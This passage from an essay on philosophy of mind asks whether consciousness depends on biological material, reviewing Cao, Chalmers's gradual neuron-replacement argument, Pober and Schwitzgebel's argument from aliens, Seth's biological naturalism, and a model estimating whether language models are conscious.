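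### Why a neuron is harder to replace than a mousetrap

Cao argues that Putnam underestimated how much a brain's functions restrict what it can be made of. She accepts functionalism and uses it against multiple realizability:

1. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states. Another system therefore has to match the brain's inner organization and not just its outward behaviour.
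2. The more jobs a part has to do at once, the fewer materials can do all of them.
3. The parts of a brain do a great many jobs at once, because evolution has tied sending signals to growth, repair and energy supply.
4. Very few materials, and perhaps only living cells much like ours, could therefore have the same organization as a whole brain.

The second step is easy to miss in the usual examples of multiple realization, such as mousetraps, because each has one simple job. The third step rests on discoveries about the brain made since Putnam's time. For instance, neurons use the gas nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes through cell membranes, so it can affect nearby cells without a synapse. Anil Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulation of it, at an unmanageable number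 of places.

Glial cells, which biologists once regarded mainly as support for neurons, also take part in signalling. Astrocytes, one type of glial cell, help to regulate synapses, and experiments on fruit flies show that they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Besides delivering fuel, blood affects how neurons behave through its volume and the chemicals it carries, and blood vessels can signal to axons with nitric oxide. Cells use ATP to carry energy, but neurons and astrocytes also release it as a signal. Seth adds that some spikes may protect a neuron by preventing harmful by-products of its metabolism from building up.

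A material can be necessary even if its most obvious properties are not. The brain's greyish-pink colour has nothing to do with its work, for example, but Cao points out that a green brain may still be impossible, because perhaps no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

Evolution makes such dependencies likely because it builds new functions on whatever is already there. In the 1990s, for example, Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. As Seth recounts, some of the circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to overcome this by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

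Thompson's chips also suggest a limit to Cao's argument. An evolved circuit may stop working on another chip, but an engineer might still design a different circuit that does the same job without depending on temperature. Likewise, the brain may use nitric oxide for memory even though memory could work without it. Cao can reply that a mind is not a single job with a clear result, and that for a functionalist its inner workings must be reproduced too. Her argument is therefore strongest for a complete human mind and weakest for a task like matching numbers of dots, as she accepts.

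Animals provide some evidence against requiring artificial hardware to match a brain too closely. Crabs can produce similar stomach rhythms with different numbers of ion channels, and octopuses seem to store memories at different synapses than cuttlefish do. Chirimuuta has argued that living material can be crucial to a brain even though the brain's functions are multiply realized, because organisms keep larger patterns steady while their cells change. Cao agrees that such patterns would be useful in explanations but doubts that there are many. All these variations occur among living cells, so they show that brains can differ in detail and still work, but not that a brain could work in silicon.

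### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

One thought experiment seems to avoid all these biological questions. Suppose a surgeon replaces your neurons one by one with chips, and each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would have. Your behaviour never changes, and at the end you still say you can see the room and feel your feet. The philosopher David Chalmers, who developed this scenario in the 1990s, asked what would happen to your experience. If it faded, you would become badly mistaken about your own mind while still reasoning normally. Chalmers found this hard to believe, so he concluded that your experience would survive and that silicon can therefore support consciousness.

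Block objects that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biological material, your experience would change during the operation even if you kept saying the same things. Seth adds that people can fail to notice a change in their experience. These replies are consistent, but anyone who accepts them must also accept that a person's sincere reports could come to have no relation to what the person feels.

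Cao and Godfrey-Smith instead question whether a chip could ever behave exactly like a neuron. Godfrey-Smith's simplest example is timing. If a chip in a barn owl's brainstem passed on the signal from one ear 73 microseconds late, a sound from straight ahead would seem to come from about 30 degrees to one side. Engineers could correct an error of that size, but some smaller difference would remain. Godfrey-Smith holds that systems can be more or less similar in function but never perfect duplicates. Small differences would build up as the surgeon replaced more neurons, so there is no reason to assume that experience would stay the same.

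Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy. Suppose the same input makes a neuron fire anywhere from 18 to 22 times. A chip that fires 19 times is then as good as the neuron, which might have fired 19 times itself. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so the range keeps moving, and that the effects accumulate.

This reply shows that a brain with chips would gradually diverge from the brain it replaced. But two living copies of the same brain would also diverge, because of the same noise, and nobody would expect one of them to lose consciousness. The important question is therefore whether the chips would cause the kind of differences that matter to experience, and the thought experiment can't settle it. Godfrey-Smith claims only that the objections leave open whether biology matters.

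Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with the critics that a silicon chip probably could not do everything a neuron does, but they emphasize that this does not rule out other kinds of conscious machine. No watchmaker could replace the gears of a mechanical watch one at a time with parts of a quartz watch and keep it running throughout, but quartz watches still keep time. A chip might likewise be useless in a human brain but work well in a very different kind of mind.

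### Conscious aliens

Pober and Schwitzgebel ask how "substrate-flexible" a property is, meaning how many different physical materials or arrangements can have it. They avoid the expression "substrate independence" because almost nothing is independent of what it is made of. Being a cup is very flexible, though nobody can make a cup out of air, while being a hydrogen atom is hardly flexible at all. Flexibility also depends on how finely one describes the property, as in Bechtel and Mundale's objection about grain, so human-like consciousness may be much less flexible than consciousness in general.

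Their argument that consciousness is substantially flexible uses aliens instead of chips:

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

There are about a trillion galaxies, so the first premise requires only one such species per billion galaxies. The median estimate in one survey of scientists was more than one technological civilization per galaxy.

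Pober and Schwitzgebel use evidence from chemistry to support the second premise. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but there are about 10⁵⁴ possible sets, and a partial search found thousands with similarly useful properties. In places where the main liquid is sulphuric acid instead of water, living things might also use silicon in many of their molecules. Those molecules would still need a carbon backbone, because life with a silicon backbone is almost certainly impossible. Pober and Schwitzgebel also expect alien control systems to vary because nervous systems vary on Earth, where many mollusc neurons receive and send signals along the same branches.

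The third premise relies on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Unless they have evidence otherwise, astronomers assume that the Earth is not in a special position in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that humans are not special among species with similarly sophisticated behaviour. If only 2% of such species were conscious, we would be remarkably lucky to be among them. If 20% were, there would be at least 200 conscious species, and it would be strange if they all shared our chemistry.

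The appeal to luck is open to doubt. Only conscious beings can wonder whether they are lucky to be conscious, so they would find themselves among the 2% however rare consciousness was. Similarly, we shouldn't be surprised to live on a planet with liquid water, even if most planets have none. But Pober and Schwitzgebel have another reason for the premise. They think that if only some sophisticated species were conscious, the others should lack some important ability, and they see no reason why a different chemistry would always lead to this.

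Even if the argument succeeds, it applies most directly to organisms that evolved. All the aliens presumably grow, use energy and repair themselves, so they could have very different chemistry and still share whatever makes living things conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that aliens give us no such reason for computer chips. Schwitzgebel thinks once we accept that beings with very different chemistries can be conscious, anyone who excludes silicon has to explain why.

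This argument seems to favor Pober's position, because it covers only materials in which sophisticated life is likely to evolve. But it does count against the view that consciousness depends on the specific molecules in our brains.

### Must a conscious system be alive?

Of 582 AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024, 25% expected conscious machines within ten years and 70% by 2100, according to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*. Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on current trends. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

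Seth begins with perception, which he describes as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also guesses at the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and Seth thinks these guesses underlie emotions and moods. Their main purpose is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Even single cells need to stay alive, and they constantly rebuild the parts they are made of. A living cell therefore makes itself, unlike a car factory, which makes only cars. For this reason, Seth argues, one can't separate what a cell does from what it is, whereas one can separate a program from the computer that runs it.

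This is why Seth does not think simulating a brain would be enough for consciousness. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, and a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a computation. Intelligence is different because it concerns what a system can do. A computer that finds good chess moves is playing chess, or at least a version of it. Seth can therefore accept that an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture and still deny that it experienced anything.

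Seth gives a plausible account of why animals' feelings concern their survival. It is less clear why anything without a body to maintain should have no experience at all, since experiencing colour has no obvious connection with staying alive. Some sympathetic critics also have doubts. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it probably relies too heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, goes further, calling it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of, because very simple systems and hybrids of evolved and engineered materials have unexpected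 abilities.

Biological naturalists who say that consciousness needs living material may mean that it requires some function only living material can carry out, or that it requires the material itself, even if something else could carry out all the same functions. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, uses this distinction to separate Cao from Block. Cao thinks that biology matters because of what it does, while Block suspects that it makes a further contribution of its own. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, draw a similar distinction between indirect and direct constraints on a substrate. They interpret the weaker form of Seth's view as an indirect constraint, because it requires a way of regulating the body that only living things may be capable of. In the stronger form, function and material can't be separated.

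An indirect constraint is much easier to test than a direct one. If someone claims that only living cells can regulate themselves in the necessary way, engineers can try to build a machine that does so. Under a direct constraint, a machine that lacked only the right material would behave just like a conscious animal, so its behavior would not reveal that it wasn't conscious.

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, challenges both kinds of claim with the example of a frog, assumed to be conscious. Anyone who says computers can't be conscious because they lack some function has to show that they could never match a frog's behaviour and general abilities. Robots still cope poorly with the physical world, but they are improving, and there is no known reason they couldn't catch up with a frog. Anyone who says the material itself rules out consciousness has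 to accept that a robot could learn, pursue goals and avoid harm as flexibly as a frog without being conscious. Consciousness would then make no difference to any of the abilities psychologists usually associate with it. That is possible, but Schwitzgebel thinks it needs an argument, and the comparison of wooden boats shows why animals can't provide one.

Contrary to Block, Pelczar holds that a brain's inner workings don't matter to the mind, as long as its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. He accepts that a computer could have a mind even if it looked up every response in an enormous set of spreadsheets. If he is right, research on whether crows and monkeys use the same circuits is irrelevant to whether they have the same mental states. His view is hard to reconcile with how psychologists work, since they distinguish a pupil who calculates answers from one who recites them,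 even when the answers are the same.

Chandaria and colleagues show how much such disagreements can affect judgements about whether an AI system is conscious. They describe five levels at which the basis of consciousness might lie: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintaining organism, and the organism together with its environment. Their statistical model combines evidence about a system at each level with a person's confidence that the basis lies at that level. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions they entered. These numbers illustrate how the assumptions affect the result and are not estimates of how likely the models are to be conscious.

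Studying more animals would do little to narrow this range, because every animal with complex behaviour is also alive. Researchers would learn more from systems that have one without the other. A robot that maintained itself as well as a frog does would have many of an organism's functions without its cells. Brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, have the cells but lack the rest of the organism. Godfrey-Smith expects organoids, and hybrids of neurons and electronics, to raise practical questions about consciousness quite soon. Organoids will be difficult to test for pain because they can't show it by tending a wound or avoiding a chamber.
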